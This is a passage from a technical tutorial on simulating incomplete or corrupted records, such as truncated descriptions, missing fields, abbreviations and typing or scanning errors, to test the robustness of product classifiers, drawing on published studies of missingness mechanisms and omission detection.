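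The definition specifies which results are allowed but not how likely each one is. A seven-word description has 126 shortened versions, not counting the empty one, and the published example could have come from keeping the first five words, the five most important ones, or five at random. Gholamian and colleagues describe their method as random removal, but they prompted a language model for the five most important words. Their amputation results therefore probably understate the harm that random deletion to the same length would do.

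### Which words survive

Suppose a reader needs m particular words to identify the class. Under independent deletion each word survives with probability 1 − p, whatever happens to the others, so the probability that all m survive is

(1 − p)^m

If a fifth of the words are deleted at random, a word the classifier needs survives 80% of the time. Two such words both survive 64% of the time, and five all survive 33% of the time. Accuracy therefore falls much more for classes identified by a combination of words than for classes identified by a single word.

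Repetition makes information more likely to survive. If any one of r words is enough, the reader loses the information only when all r are dropped, so it survives with probability 1 − p^r. In the phone case example, suppose the reader needs "phone" and either "case" or "Cover". At p = 0.2, the chance that enough words survive is 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 77%, compared with 64% if the reader needs both "phone" and "case".

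Longer texts can be repetitive. For *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) needed clinical notes that completely lacked a given fact. Of the 1,791 facts they located in the notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, but only 71 of the results passed their checks. The others failed mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally. Deleting a tenth of the words from texts like these probably removes much less than a tenth of the information.

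Truncating a text after k words keeps all the needed words, however many there are, if the last of them is at or before position k. Otherwise it loses at least one. "Phone" and "case" are the fourth and fifth words, so truncating after five words always keeps both, and truncating after four never does. Independent deletion that leaves the same number of words on average keeps both 51% of the time at five words and 33% at four, so truncation is gentler at five words but much harsher at four.

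The sender's word order therefore determines how much useful information a short field cuts off. If someone enters the same product as "Mobile phone case cover brown Samsung ALC820", a 25-character cut leaves "Mobile phone case cover b", which still identifies the class. Language also matters, because English puts the main noun at the end of a phrase like "mobile phone case", while French puts it first. The same cut turns "Coque de téléphone mobile Samsung marron" into "Coque de téléphone mobile", which still names a phone case.

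If catalogue entries always start with the brand but real senders start with the product, truncating the catalogue text will exaggerate the damage. Amputation can't correct this because it keeps the catalogue's word order. The researcher would have to check where senders put the product type in real records and rearrange the clean text to match before cutting it.

### Setting the severity from real records

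Labelling damaged records is expensive, but measuring their length is not. A researcher can use unlabelled records to decide how much to remove:

1. Collect real damaged records and count the words in each.
2. For each clean description, draw one of those counts at random.
3. If the description is longer than that, shorten it to the drawn length. If not, leave it alone.
4. Compare the lengths of the results with the real ones. If many clean descriptions were already shorter than their targets, the results will be too short overall.

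Cutting every text to the average length can give badly wrong results. Suppose half the real records have three words and half have seven, for an average of five. Cutting every phone-case description to five words always keeps "case". Cutting each one to either three or seven words at random loses "case" half the time, as would happen in practice if the senders used the catalogue's word order.

The distribution of text lengths helps to identify why text is missing. If many records have exactly 25 characters, the field probably has a length limit, and the simulation should cut longer texts to 25 characters. If the lengths vary smoothly, people are probably choosing how much to write, and the researcher then needs to find out which words they leave out.

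Drawing lengths at random assumes that the loss is unrelated to the content, which is often false. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, examined 6,475 stored answers from AI systems to questions about brands, many of them cut short during collection. In one part of the collection, which capped answers at 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 returned 136 empty answers. These were all for 43 of the 250 questions, and the model's other answers to those 43 questions were unusually long, with a median of 4,104 characters against 2,654 elsewhere. Emptying 136 answers at random would not reproduce this pattern. Drawing lengths separately for each source system or type of sender partly addresses the problem, and this information is often recorded even when the class is unlabelled.

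Where no real records exist, a researcher can still test a range of missing rates. In *Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Modalities via Semantic-aware Completeness based Reconstruction*, Choi, Joe and colleagues (2026) predict people's opinions from text, sound and video. They train on data with a missing rate drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and test at ten rates from 0 to 0.9. This shows how quickly performance falls as the rate rises, but not which rate a developer should expect.

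Choi and colleagues also argue that the share of missing words is a poor measure of severity. Deleting only "love" may remove the opinion from a sentence, while deleting many neutral words leaves it intact. They instead train a classifier on complete text and record the probability it gives to the correct class after the deletions. This measure is sensible, but it also reflects that classifier's weaknesses, so a robustness test should compute it with a different model from the one being tested.

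### Whether the damage leaves a trace

Text cut off mid-word, such as "Samsung ALC820 mobile pho", is visibly incomplete. Operators that remove whole words usually leave no trace, so a careful person could file "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone" under phones without suspecting that anything is missing. Choi and colleagues instead replace each missing word with a marker for an unknown word, which gives the model the number and position of the missing words. Few real damaged records contain this information, so a test with markers may be too easy.

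In ordinary prose, the last character often shows whether a text was cut off. Żatuchin counted an answer as complete if, ignoring spaces and formatting marks, it ended with an emoji or a character that closes a sentence, bracket, quotation or table row. By this test, 83.1% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash in the capped part of the collection stopped mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% for GPT-5.2. The test is useless for product descriptions, which rarely end in a full stop, and even the clean phone-case description would fail it. For product descriptions, checking whether the text exactly fills its field works better.

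Clues such as text length can also mislead a classifier. Żatuchin trained classifiers to tell which of five systems had written an answer. One that used only the length of each answer was right 37.0% of the time, compared with 31.5% for always guessing the most common system. After he cut every answer to its first 800 characters, its accuracy fell to 31.7%. The full classifier, which read the text, relied little on length, and its accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 97.8%.

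Truncation affected sentiment scores much more. In another part of the collection, a storage fault had cut Gemini's answers to a median of 104 characters, and GPT-5.2's answers seemed more positive by 0.511 on a scale from −1 to 1. Cutting GPT-5.2's answers to matching lengths reduced the gap to 0.043. A simulation that shortens some classes more than others can create the same kind of misleading difference. Unless real damage is uneven in the same way, the classifier may learn to detect truncation instead of identifying the product.

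### Do language models notice what is missing?

A classifier can give the right answer without detecting a gap, but a system that detects one can ask the sender for more detail or pass the record to a person. AbsenceBench tests a very easy version of this detection. Fu and colleagues gave a language model an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. They used poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The test had 4,302 items, which averaged about 5,000 tokens for the two versions together.

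They scored the answers by micro F1, which pools the lines from all the documents before calculating precision and recall. Recall alone would have rewarded a model for copying the entire original. The table gives percentage scores for five of the 14 models. "Reasoning" means the model worked through the problem in writing before answering.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
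| Gemini-2.5-flash, reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet, reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 32.8 | 58.7 | 29.0 | 40.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A short conventional program could solve every item by comparing the two versions. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, so light damage may be the easiest to overlook.

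Finding added lines was far easier than finding omitted ones. Three models scored about 99.5% on poems with extra lines and at least 86.2% on code. But the extra lines came from a *Harry Potter* dataset, and a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem even without the original for comparison. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage by inserting lines that suited the document, such as invented clauses in a contract. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku, all released in 2025. Added lines were still easier to find, and the models remained well short of a perfect score on omissions, though newer models may do better.

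Fu and colleagues suspect that models miss deleted lines because the attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, has no token to attend to where a line is gone. When they put the words "missing line" in each gap, Claude-3.7-Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama-4-Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because showing where the gaps are would make the task easier for anyone.

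In practice, nobody has the original text to compare against. Fox and colleagues came closer to real conditions by giving language models the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note below the correct version, where guessing gives 0.50. Across eight ways of asking, the result was 0.79 to 0.94 when the note contained an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. With the best of the eight, omissions were harder to detect when the same fact still appeared elsewhere in the note (0.53, close to guessing) than when it was removed completely (0.69).

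Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the correct ones. The best ordinary scoring method flagged 8.3% and 6.5%.

A product classifier has no transcript, but it could check for facts every description should contain, such as the kind of product. This check would catch "Samsung ALC820", which names no kind of product, but would miss "Samsung ALC820 mobile phone", which names the wrong kind.

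### Damage upstream and the model's own limit

Many classifiers shorten text themselves. Gupta and colleagues set a maximum of 512 tokens for the two models they trained on product titles, and software normally discards any text over such a limit before it reaches the model. The developer still has the full text and can raise the limit, split the text into parts or choose another model. None of these remedies can recover text that a database field cut off upstream. The output limit that shortened Gemini's answers also counts as upstream damage for any classifier that later processes them.

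Confusing simulated truncation with the classifier's own token limit can spoil a test on long documents. Suppose a complaint has 2,000 words and the simulation keeps the first 1,000. A classifier with a 512-token limit receives the same opening in both versions, so its score can't change. It appears robust, but it never received the second half of the clean version either. Random deletion can even raise the score, because removing early words brings later ones inside the limit. Product descriptions are generally too short for this to happen. For longer texts, the researcher should record how many tokens reach the model before and after the damage, and report results separately for texts that exceed the limit.

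## Simulating missing fields

When a seller skips the "Material" box, the record lacks that entire field, even if the seller fills in the rest carefully. To simulate this, a researcher has to decide which fields to remove from which records, and what text the classifier receives in place of each missing field.

### Records and masks

Write a complete record with d fields as Y = (Y₁, …, Y_d). A mask M = (M₁, …, M_d) has a 1 for every field that will be absent and a 0 for every field that stays. Together they give the damaged record X:

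X_j = * if M_j = 1, and X_j = Y_j if M_j = 0

The asterisk stands for a missing value, a notation from *Bernoulli amputation* (Hofert, Jackson and Hagenbuch, 2026), which presents a method for removing values from complete tables. The documentation from amices, the group behind the R package mice, marks a missing value with 0 and an observed one with 1. Other programs may use the opposite coding, so anyone who copies a mask between programs without checking may blank the fields they meant to keep.

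Here is the phone case with an invented price added and the material removed:

| | Description | Price | Brand | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown | €9 | Samsung | Brown | Leather |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X | Samsung ALC820 mobile phone case Cover Brown | €9 | Samsung | Brown | * |

The label, Mobile Phone Cases, stays outside the mask.

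### Three missingness mechanisms

A missingness mechanism describes whether and how the chance that a value is missing depends on the data. The usual division into three kinds goes back to a 1976 paper by the statistician Donald Rubin. Hofert and colleagues define the three kinds using P(M = m | Y = y), the probability of a mask m given a complete record y.

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR).** P(M = m | Y = y) = P(M = m | Y = y′) for every mask m and every pair of records y and y′. The data have no influence on the gaps.
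- **Missing at random (MAR).** The same equation holds whenever y and y′ agree on all the fields that m leaves in place. The gaps may depend on what remains visible, but not on what has gone.
- **Missing not at random (MNAR).** For at least one mask, two records agree on all the remaining fields but have different probabilities of receiving that mask. The gaps depend on the missing values themselves.

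The term "missing at random" is misleading because the chance of a gap can vary greatly between records. The table gives one invented rule for each kind of missingness, applied to the material field.

| Mechanism | Chance that the material is blank | Possible cause | Chance for the phone case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | 35% for every record | An import program loses values | 35% |
| MAR | 60% if the price is under €10, otherwise 10% | Sellers take less trouble over cheap goods | 60% |
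| MNAR | 5% if the material is leather, otherwise 50% | Sellers advertise leather and keep quiet about plastic | 5% |

If half the goods cost less than €10 and a third are leather, each of the three rules blanks the material in 35% of records. If a report gives only the missing rate, readers can't tell which rule the simulation used.

The price rule is MAR only if the price itself is never missing. If the simulation also blanks some prices, whether the material is missing depends partly on prices that are missing too, so the mechanism is MNAR. Hofert and colleagues give a working test that classes a mechanism as MAR if a field's chance of being blank depends only on other fields, but their formal definition also requires the values it depends on to be observed. In their illustration of MAR, the governing column is always complete.

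A few lines of code can produce each mechanism. Hayat and Hasan (2024), in *A Context-Aware Approach for Enhancing Data Imputation with Pre-trained Language Models*, used these recipes on tables of measurements, such as the chemical contents of wines:

1. For MCAR, remove a random 30% of the values in each column.
2. For MAR, take the rows with the lowest 30% of values in one column, usually the first, and remove a random 60% of the values in the other columns of those rows.
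3. For MNAR, remove every value that falls in the lowest 30% of its own column.

The MAR recipe removes only 18% of the values in each affected column (60% of 30%), while the other two remove 30%, so comparing scores across the three would mix the effect of the mechanism with that of the amount. The MNAR recipe removes all the low values and no others, so every gap marks a low value. Hayat and Hasan found that describing each gap in words beat the best method of filling it with an estimate by 5.6 to 13.6 percentage points on three tables damaged this way. Part of that lead may come from the recipe, because filling a gap with a plausible number hides the fact that the value was missing.

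### Multivariate amputation

The simplest way to simulate gaps in several fields is to treat each field separately, but this makes it difficult to relate a gap in one field to a gap in another, according to amices. Suppose brand, colour and material are each blank in 30% of records. If the gaps are independent, all three fields are blank in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of records. If the same sellers skip all three, the figure is 30%. A classifier that handles one missing field well may fail when all three are missing.

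Schouten, Lugtig and Vink (2018), in *Generating missing values for simulation purposes*, therefore developed a procedure that blanks combinations of fields. It works as follows, with invented settings for a set of products:

1. **Choose the patterns.** Each pattern is a set of fields that disappear together. Pattern A removes only the material. Pattern B removes brand, colour and material.
2. **Assign the records.** The program shuffles the records and makes each one a candidate for a single pattern, here 70% for A and 30% for B. A candidate may still escape damage.
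3. **Compute a weighted score.** For each record, the program multiplies the fields by chosen weights and adds the results: s = w₁Y₁ + … + w_dY_d. It first rescales each field to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose pattern A has a weight of −1 on price and 0 on everything else. The phone case, priced 1.2 standard deviations below average, scores 1.2. A luxury case priced 1.2 above average scores −1.2.
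4. **Turn the score into a probability.** The usual formula is the logistic curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + s)), where the constant w₀ raises or lowers all the probabilities together. With w₀ = −1, the cheap case has a 55% chance of losing its material and the luxury case 10%.
5. **Draw.** The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each record and applies the pattern if the number is below p.

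The weights determine the missingness mechanism. If all weights are zero, the mechanism is MCAR. If only fields that the pattern leaves in place have nonzero weights, it is MAR. If any field that the pattern removes has a nonzero weight, it is MNAR.

The curve in step 4 needn't favour high scores. R Documentation's *ampute*, the manual page for the R version, describes an alternative in which the user groups the records by score and sets each group's relative odds of damage. Giving the middle groups the highest odds would suit a shop where cheap listings come from a complete template, expensive ones get careful attention, and mid-priced ones get neither.

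Step 3 needs numbers, but product data often includes categories and free text. According to RDocumentation's *ampute*, users should turn each categorical field into dummies, columns that hold 1 or 0 for a value such as "leather". This doesn't work for free text, which has no fixed list of values. In *MVIAnalyzer*, Restat, Tejkl and Störl (2025) converted categories to numbers but left out fields such as names, which would have needed a more elaborate model. The word count of a product description is a simple substitute for its text, and a sensible one if sellers who write little also skip fields.

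Restat and colleagues ran the procedure with four kinds of pattern, all three mechanisms and five missing rates from 0.1 to 0.9, an unusually broad set of 60 combinations. They cite a review of 111 publications from 2006 to 2017, in which about half considered only MCAR and only a few considered MNAR. In a later review of 48 publications, MAR was the most common mechanism, but MNAR was still rare.

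Software makes it easy to skip these choices. If the user specifies no pattern, the Python version, pyampute, removes a randomly chosen half of the fields under MAR, and records with higher scores are more likely to lose them. There is no reason to expect sellers to leave fields blank in this way.

### Bernoulli amputation

Hofert and colleagues object that somebody has to write out every pattern by hand. Three optional fields allow seven patterns, but twenty allow more than a million. A user will specify only a handful, and the program can't produce any others. This matters little in the phone example but a good deal for laptops or cameras, which can have dozens of optional fields.

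Their alternative is to choose a probability for each field and a rule for how strongly the gaps go together. The name refers to the Bernoulli distribution, which describes a single yes-or-no outcome such as whether a field is blank. The rule is a copula, a joint distribution of several numbers, each of which is uniform between 0 and 1 when taken alone. For each record, the program does the following:

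1. Set a probability p_j that each field j is blank. This can be a constant or can depend on the record, for example through the logistic curve above.
2. Draw numbers U₁, …, U_d from the copula. With the common Gaussian copula, this means drawing d correlated values from a normal distribution and converting each to its percentile.
3. Blank field j if U_j > 1 − p_j.

If the correlation between the normal values is 0, the gaps are independent. If it is 1, all the U_j are equal. Then if the brand has a 10% chance of being blank, the colour 20% and the material 50%, any record that loses its brand also loses the other two. Values in between give partial dependence, but the correlation between the gaps differs from the correlation between the normal values. When each field is blank a third of the time, Hofert and colleagues need a correlation of about 0.72 between the normal values to get 0.5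 between the gaps. Two fields are then blank together in 22% of records, compared with 11% if they were independent.

The method can also link different records. If a seller uploaded 200 listings from a spreadsheet with no material column, all 200 would lack that field. Schouten's procedure can't reproduce this because it shuffles the records and makes a separate random draw for each one. If each record keeps the same chance of a gap, linking the gaps needn't change the classifier's average accuracy over many simulations, but its accuracy on a single seller's goods would vary far more.

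Bernoulli amputation still requires judgement, since a user who doesn't know which fields go missing together has no better basis for choosing a copula than for choosing patterns. Hofert and colleagues set aside the question of which patterns suit which data, and illustrate the method on a table of 32 cars and a set of share returns. If a shop has real incomplete records, even unlabelled ones, a researcher can avoid part of the problem by copying their masks. Each clean record takes the mask of a real record with a similar price and description length, so fields that sellers skip together also disappear together in the simulation. Copying can't capture cases where a field's value affects whether it is missing, because the researcher can't match records on unrecorded values.

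### From missing values to any error

A mask can mark where any error goes. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates tools for damaging and cleaning tables. It uses a Python library called tab_err, which has separate settings for what happens to a value (the error type), where errors fall (the error mechanism) and how many there are (the error rate).

The mechanisms extend Rubin's three:

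| Mechanism | The chance of an error depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors completely at random (ECAR) | Nothing in the data | Any brand may contain a typo |
| Errors at random (EAR) | Another column | Typos in the brand are more common on cheap goods |
| Errors not at random (ENAR) | The same column | Typos are more common in long brand names |

Besides missing values, the documentation for tab_err lists typos, values in the wrong unit, extraneous text around a value, and mojibake, the garbled characters that appear when a program reads text in the wrong encoding. Because the library produces a mask before it applies the error, a researcher could blank the material of cheap goods in one test and misspell it in the same records in the next. The difference between the two scores would show how much more a misspelled value helps the classifier than a missing one.

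The missing rate also needs a definition. Chandler and colleagues count the share of cells that contain errors, while Restat and colleagues count the share of records with at least one gap. If three fields are each blank in 30% of records, independently of one another, the missing rate over those fields is 30% counted by cell and 66% counted by record.

### Dependency graphs

When several fields influence one another's gaps, a diagram is easier to check than a list of formulas. Zhu and colleagues, whose search for the most harmful errors appeared earlier, describe each kind of damage with a dependency graph. It has a node for each clean field, a node for its damaged counterpart, and nodes for random noise. An arrow into a damaged field means that the node at the other end helps determine its value. For the rule about cheap goods, three arrows lead to the damaged material:

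Y_price → X_material, Y_material → X_material, N → X_material

Here N is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each record. The graph shows only which values matter, so a formula has to supply the details:

X_material = * if Y_price < €10 and N ≤ 0.60; otherwise X_material = Y_material

This mechanism blanks the material in 60% of records priced under €10 and in no others. Adding the condition that Y_material is plastic would make it missing not at random (MNAR). The graph's arrows describe only how errors arise, so an arrow from price to missing material does not imply that price affects what a case is made of. An optional extra node determines whether the whole record enters the dataset, which covers sellers who never list their cheapest goods.

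No arrow may leave a damaged field, so the graph can't directly express "if the brand is blank, blank the material too". But the same noise variable N can feed both fields. If both go blank when N ≤ 0.30, they always disappear together, which gives the same result as a copula with a correlation of 1.

Whether a field is missing can also depend on the class. When Zhu and colleagues exhaustively searched patterns of missing training data in employee records, the 16 most damaging all depended on both the missing field's own value and the class. A test of a product classifier should therefore include at least one rule of this kind, such as removing the material field more often from plastic phone cases than from other plastic goods.

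### Gaps in census tables

Real gaps seem to be mostly systematic, at least in official statistics. Zhu and colleagues collected 398 public census tables containing more than 1,100 columns with gaps. For each column, they trained a model to use the other attributes to predict whether a value was missing. In 91% of the columns, the predictions had an F1 above 0.9. If the values had been missing completely at random, the other attributes would not have helped predict which ones were missing.

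The figure would probably be lower for product data. Many surveys include follow-up questions that apply only to some people, which Restat and colleagues give as their example of MAR, and earlier answers almost always determine where those gaps fall. A high F1 can also come from an imbalanced column, as it did for the classifier that labelled every charger a phone case. A model that always predicts "blank" would pass the 0.9 threshold on any column that is more than about 82% blank. Still, these two effects are unlikely to explain the result for 91% of more than 1,100 columns, and shop data also has systematic gaps, since a phone case has no screen size or battery life to enter.

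A test that blanks fields uniformly can therefore have the right missing rate and still misjudge how much accuracy falls. Suppose the earlier rule, which blanks the material in 60% of goods under €10 and 10% of the rest, is applied to a test set split evenly between the two groups. Suppose also that blanking the material turns a right answer into a wrong one for 40% of the affected cheap goods, which have thin descriptions, and for none of the others. Accuracy falls by 12 points, but uniform blanking at the same overall rate of 35% gives a fall of 7. If the 40% loss applies only to the expensive goods instead, the real fall is 2 points, and uniform blanking still gives 7. Without knowing which goods have the gaps, a researcher can't tell whether the uniform result is too high or too low.

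Uniform blanking also removes a clue to the product's category. If sellers of phone cases often leave the brand blank and sellers of phones never do, a blank brand is evidence that the product is a case. A classifier trained on real records can learn this. Uniform blanking would make that evidence misleading, so the test would be harder than the real task.

*MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) tests which mechanism is at work by training a model to predict which entries in a column are missing. It does this under three conditions: with the whole table, with the whole table but the positions of the gaps shuffled, and with the column itself removed. If the whole table predicts the real gaps no better than the shuffled ones, the method reports MCAR. If it does better, and removing the column makes the predictions worse, the method reports MNAR. Otherwise it reports MAR. Across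 101 datasets with simulated gaps, it identified the mechanism correctly 89% of the time.

Those tests used the true values behind the gaps, which a shop doesn't have. When Jung and colleagues gave the method only the damaged tables, its median accuracy was close to 0% for MCAR, about 65% for MAR and close to 100% for MNAR. The column now contained the missing-value symbol, so the model could locate the gaps from that symbol, and the method counted this as evidence that the gaps depended on the column.

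A researcher can still apply part of the method to real records by leaving the column out and checking whether the other fields predict its gaps better than they predict shuffled ones. This can show that the gaps depend on price or category, but not that they depend on the material itself. To check for that, the researcher has to recover a sample of the missing values, perhaps from product photographs, and see whether plastic goods are overrepresented.

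### Writing the record as text

An ordinary table can leave a missing value as an empty cell. A text classifier needs a string, so the program that writes out the record must either put something in place of the missing material or write nothing there. Each version below would come after the same description, brand and colour.

| Treatment | End of the string |
|---|---|
| Complete record | Colour: Brown. Material: Leather. |
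| Drop the field with its name | Colour: Brown. |
| Keep the name and leave the value blank | Colour: Brown. Material: . |
| Insert a general marker | Colour: Brown. Material: N/A. |
| Describe the gap | Colour: Brown. The seller did not state the material. |

All four damaged versions lack the same fact, but only three show that a value is missing. If the program drops the field, the record looks as if it came from a shop that never asks about material. The other three versions mark the gap with text that may not appear in the training data of a classifier trained on complete records. The markers also lengthen the record, so thirty empty fields, each described in a sentence, could push real information past a model's token limit.

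Sellers also type markers for missing values. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit missing values, which the database records as absent, from disguised ones, such as "Unknown" or −99. The "not available" entries that annoyed French Customs were disguised missing values. If a program writes every empty cell as "N/A", the classifier can't distinguish a field that the seller skipped from one where the seller typed "N/A". A simulation should therefore write its records with the same code as the real system, and add some disguised values if real sellers enter them.

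### Does the wording of the marker matter?

*Leveraging Language Models for Analyzing Longitudinal Experiential Data in Education* (Hayat, Khan and Hasan, 2025) compared three markers for missing values in the records of 48 students in a programming course. The records combined background details, scores from the first few weeks and answers to daily questions about how engaged the students felt. Two language models, LLaMA 2 and the smaller FLAN-T5, predicted from these records which of four grade bands each student would finish in. Students left 66% of the daily questions unanswered in the first week, so the markers made up much of the text.

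Hayat and colleagues trained and tested the models with "Skipped the question" in every missing field, then with "N/A", then with the deliberately irrelevant "Hello, World!". "Skipped the question" gave the best results. With four weeks of data, changing it to "N/A" lowered accuracy by 7.4% for LLaMA 2 and 14% for FLAN-T5. They took this as a sign that the models are sensitive to exact wording.

The paper's next paragraph seems to contradict this 14% drop. It reports drops of less than 3% for FLAN-T5 and less than 10% for LLaMA 2 across the "N/A" and "Hello, World!" experiments together, and concludes that the models are robust whichever marker is used. Including "N/A" there is probably a mistake, because the sentence refers to an incorrect descriptor and the paper elsewhere calls "N/A" contextually correct. If the smaller figures are for "Hello, World!" alone, the numbers are consistent,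 and the nonsense phrase harmed FLAN-T5 less than the standard abbreviation did.

That result makes sense because the models were trained on records containing the marker and could learn what it stood for. "Hello, World!" appears nowhere else in a student's record, so it can serve as a code for an unanswered question.

The differences may also be partly chance. Hayat and colleagues expanded the 48 records to 144 by repeating some and swapping in synonyms, then set aside about 30%, or 43 records, for testing. Each test record accounts for about 2.3 percentage points, so a drop of 14 points is about six records. Because they expanded the data before dividing it, altered copies of the same student's record could appear in both training and testing. This would raise all the scores and make small differences between markers harder to interpret.

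Hayat and Hasan also found, in earlier experiments, that a well-chosen phrase helps. They compared three general markers with descriptions written for each field, such as "Malic acid quantity missing for this wine sample", and the specific descriptions did best for both models. Among the general markers, "Missing value" usually came first, and "Value not recorded" did worse than "NaN", programmers' shorthand for "not a number". Clear English therefore doesn't explain the ranking, nor does it explain why "Hello, World!" did well in the other study. Together, the two studies give some support for describing a gap specifically, but little reason to prefer one general marker over another.

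Neither comparison included dropping the field or leaving it blank. More importantly, the models were trained on many examples of each marker, whereas a classifier trained on complete records would have no examples of it before the test. "N/A" could hurt that classifier's performance more, but a model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text may already have learned what it means.

A researcher can measure how the way gaps are written affects a classifier by keeping the masks fixed and changing only what the program writes in the gaps. Suppose a classifier scores 0.90 on complete records, 0.86 when the program drops the empty fields and 0.81 when it writes "N/A" in them. The same facts are missing in both cases, so the marker causes the extra 5-point drop, and the developer can recover those points by changing one line of code.

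## Simulating abbreviations and character errors

Abbreviations and character errors change the letters of a word, whereas truncation, omitted words and blank fields remove content from a record. For example, a sender may type "brwn" for "Brown", or a scanner may turn "mobile" into "rnobile". People can usually still read the result, so the original label tends to remain correct, but the altered word may not appear in the classifier's training data.

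### Three ways to abbreviate a word

To simulate abbreviation, a program chooses a set S of word positions and replaces the words there with short forms:

A_S(x) = (x′₁, …, x′_n), where x′_i = Abbr(x_i) if i is in S, and x′_i = x_i if not

With S = {3, 7}, the phone-case description becomes "Samsung ALC820 mob. phone case Cover brwn". The program can draw S at random, including each word with a probability p that sets the severity, but the function Abbr is harder to design.

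One option is a domain dictionary, which lists words with the short forms that people in the trade use for them. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used such a list for informal English to turn "you" into "u" and "because" into "bc". A list for card payments could take "hdw" for "hardware" from Visa's manual. A good dictionary contains only forms that people write, but it can't abbreviate words it doesn't list. If it has only one short form per word, every simulated sender also abbreviates that word the same way, so it is better to store several forms with a frequency for each.

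Rules can abbreviate any word. Two common ones keep the first few letters or drop the vowels after the first letter.

| Word | First three letters | Vowels dropped |
|---|---|---|
| mobile | mob. | mbl |
| phone | pho. | phn |
| case | cas. | cs |
| brown | bro. | brwn |
| hardware | har. | hrdwr |

Some of these look natural, but few people would write "bro." for "brown", and neither rule produces "hdw". A test built on rules alone may therefore contain many short forms that the classifier will never receive in practice.

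Reverse substitution starts from short forms found in real text and looks for places where they could stand:

1. Collect pairs of short and full forms from real records or a glossary, and count how often people use each short form.
2. Search the clean text for the full forms, longest first, so that a phrase takes priority over the words inside it.
3. Replace some of the matches, drawing the short forms in proportion to their counts.
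4. Keep the clean text alongside the result.

The search can match whole phrases, which the word-by-word formula above doesn't allow. Medical notes need this because some of their abbreviations stand for several words. In *Deciphering clinical abbreviations with a privacy protecting machine learning system*, Rajkomar, Loreaux and colleagues (2022) give the examples "HIT" for "heparin induced thrombocytopenia" and "cb" for "complicated by". They trained a model to expand such abbreviations using public web data instead of private patient records. Reverse substitution can turn public text into training pairs for this task, with the abbreviated sentence as the input and the original as the answer. The model's accuracy ranged from 92.1% to 97.1% on several external test sets.

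*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) uses the word "hybrid" for a similar compromise in spelling research. A program takes real misspellings from a list and inserts them into correct sentences, so only their placement is simulated.

### When two words share a short form

Doctors write "MS" for both "multiple sclerosis" and "mental status", as Rajkomar and colleagues point out. Abbreviation rules create many more such ambiguities. For example, dropping the vowels turns both "card" and "cord" into "crd", which matters in an electronics catalogue because a memory card and a power cord belong to different classes.

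Suppose a test set contains 300 products described only as "USB card" and 100 described only as "USB cord". Removing the vowels from "card" and "cord" turns all 400 descriptions into "USB crd". The best a classifier can do is answer "card" every time, which gives 75% accuracy but gets every cord wrong. Label preservation has failed because the text no longer determines the class. A longer description such as "power crd 2 m" would still be clear, because the other words show that "crd" means "cord".

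A researcher can find these clashes before running a test by grouping the full forms by short form and marking any group that spans more than one class. The researcher should remove clashes that come only from a rule and keep any that occur in real records. Expert readers struggle with them too. The physicians whom Rajkomar and colleagues tested expanded 88.7% of abbreviations correctly, compared with 97.6% for the model.

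Changing capitals to lower case can add further clashes. "HIT" in capitals is plainly an abbreviation, but "hit" is also an ordinary word.

### Typing errors

A typo operator usually picks some words and makes a small change in each. The table shows the four standard changes applied to "phone".

| Change | Result | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | phine | The typist hits I, the key next to O |
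| Swap | phnoe | Two letters arrive in the wrong order |
| Deletion | phne | A key press fails |
| Insertion | phoine | The finger catches a second key |

Ryu and colleagues select each word of three or more letters with probability p, then replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, swap two letters or delete one. MulTypo, a typo generator used in several 2026 studies, makes the same kinds of changes but also inserts letters, and it restricts substitutions according to the keyboard layout. Random substitutions would often produce errors such as "phzne" for "phone", which a typist is unlikely to make.

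Sperduti and Moreo also list word scrambling, which keeps the first and last letters and shuffles the rest, turning "absolute" into "alusobte". Scrambled words interest psychologists because people can still read them, but clerks working in a hurry rarely produce them.

### Scanning and handwriting errors

Recognition software confuses characters that look alike, wherever they sit on the keyboard. *The Signal in the Noise* (Hassan, Wong and Woh, 2026) gives the examples "remdesivlr" for the drug remdesivir and "C0vid-l9" for COVID-19. A realistic operator would use a confusion table, which lists how often the software mistakes each character for each of the others. Building the table requires some of the software's real output and a correct transcript to compare it with.

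Even a good confusion table covers only part of the damage. In *From Transcription to Semantic Corpus Analysis*, de la Selle (2026) added simulated handwriting-recognition errors and scribal abbreviations to Latin texts, each at a target rate. He notes that this leaves out wrongly divided lines, lines read in the wrong order, and running heads or marginal notes mixed into the text. Similar errors can occur with an invoice. If the software reads across two columns, it could give the phone case the colour of the item beside it, even if it reads every letter correctly.

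### Character error rate

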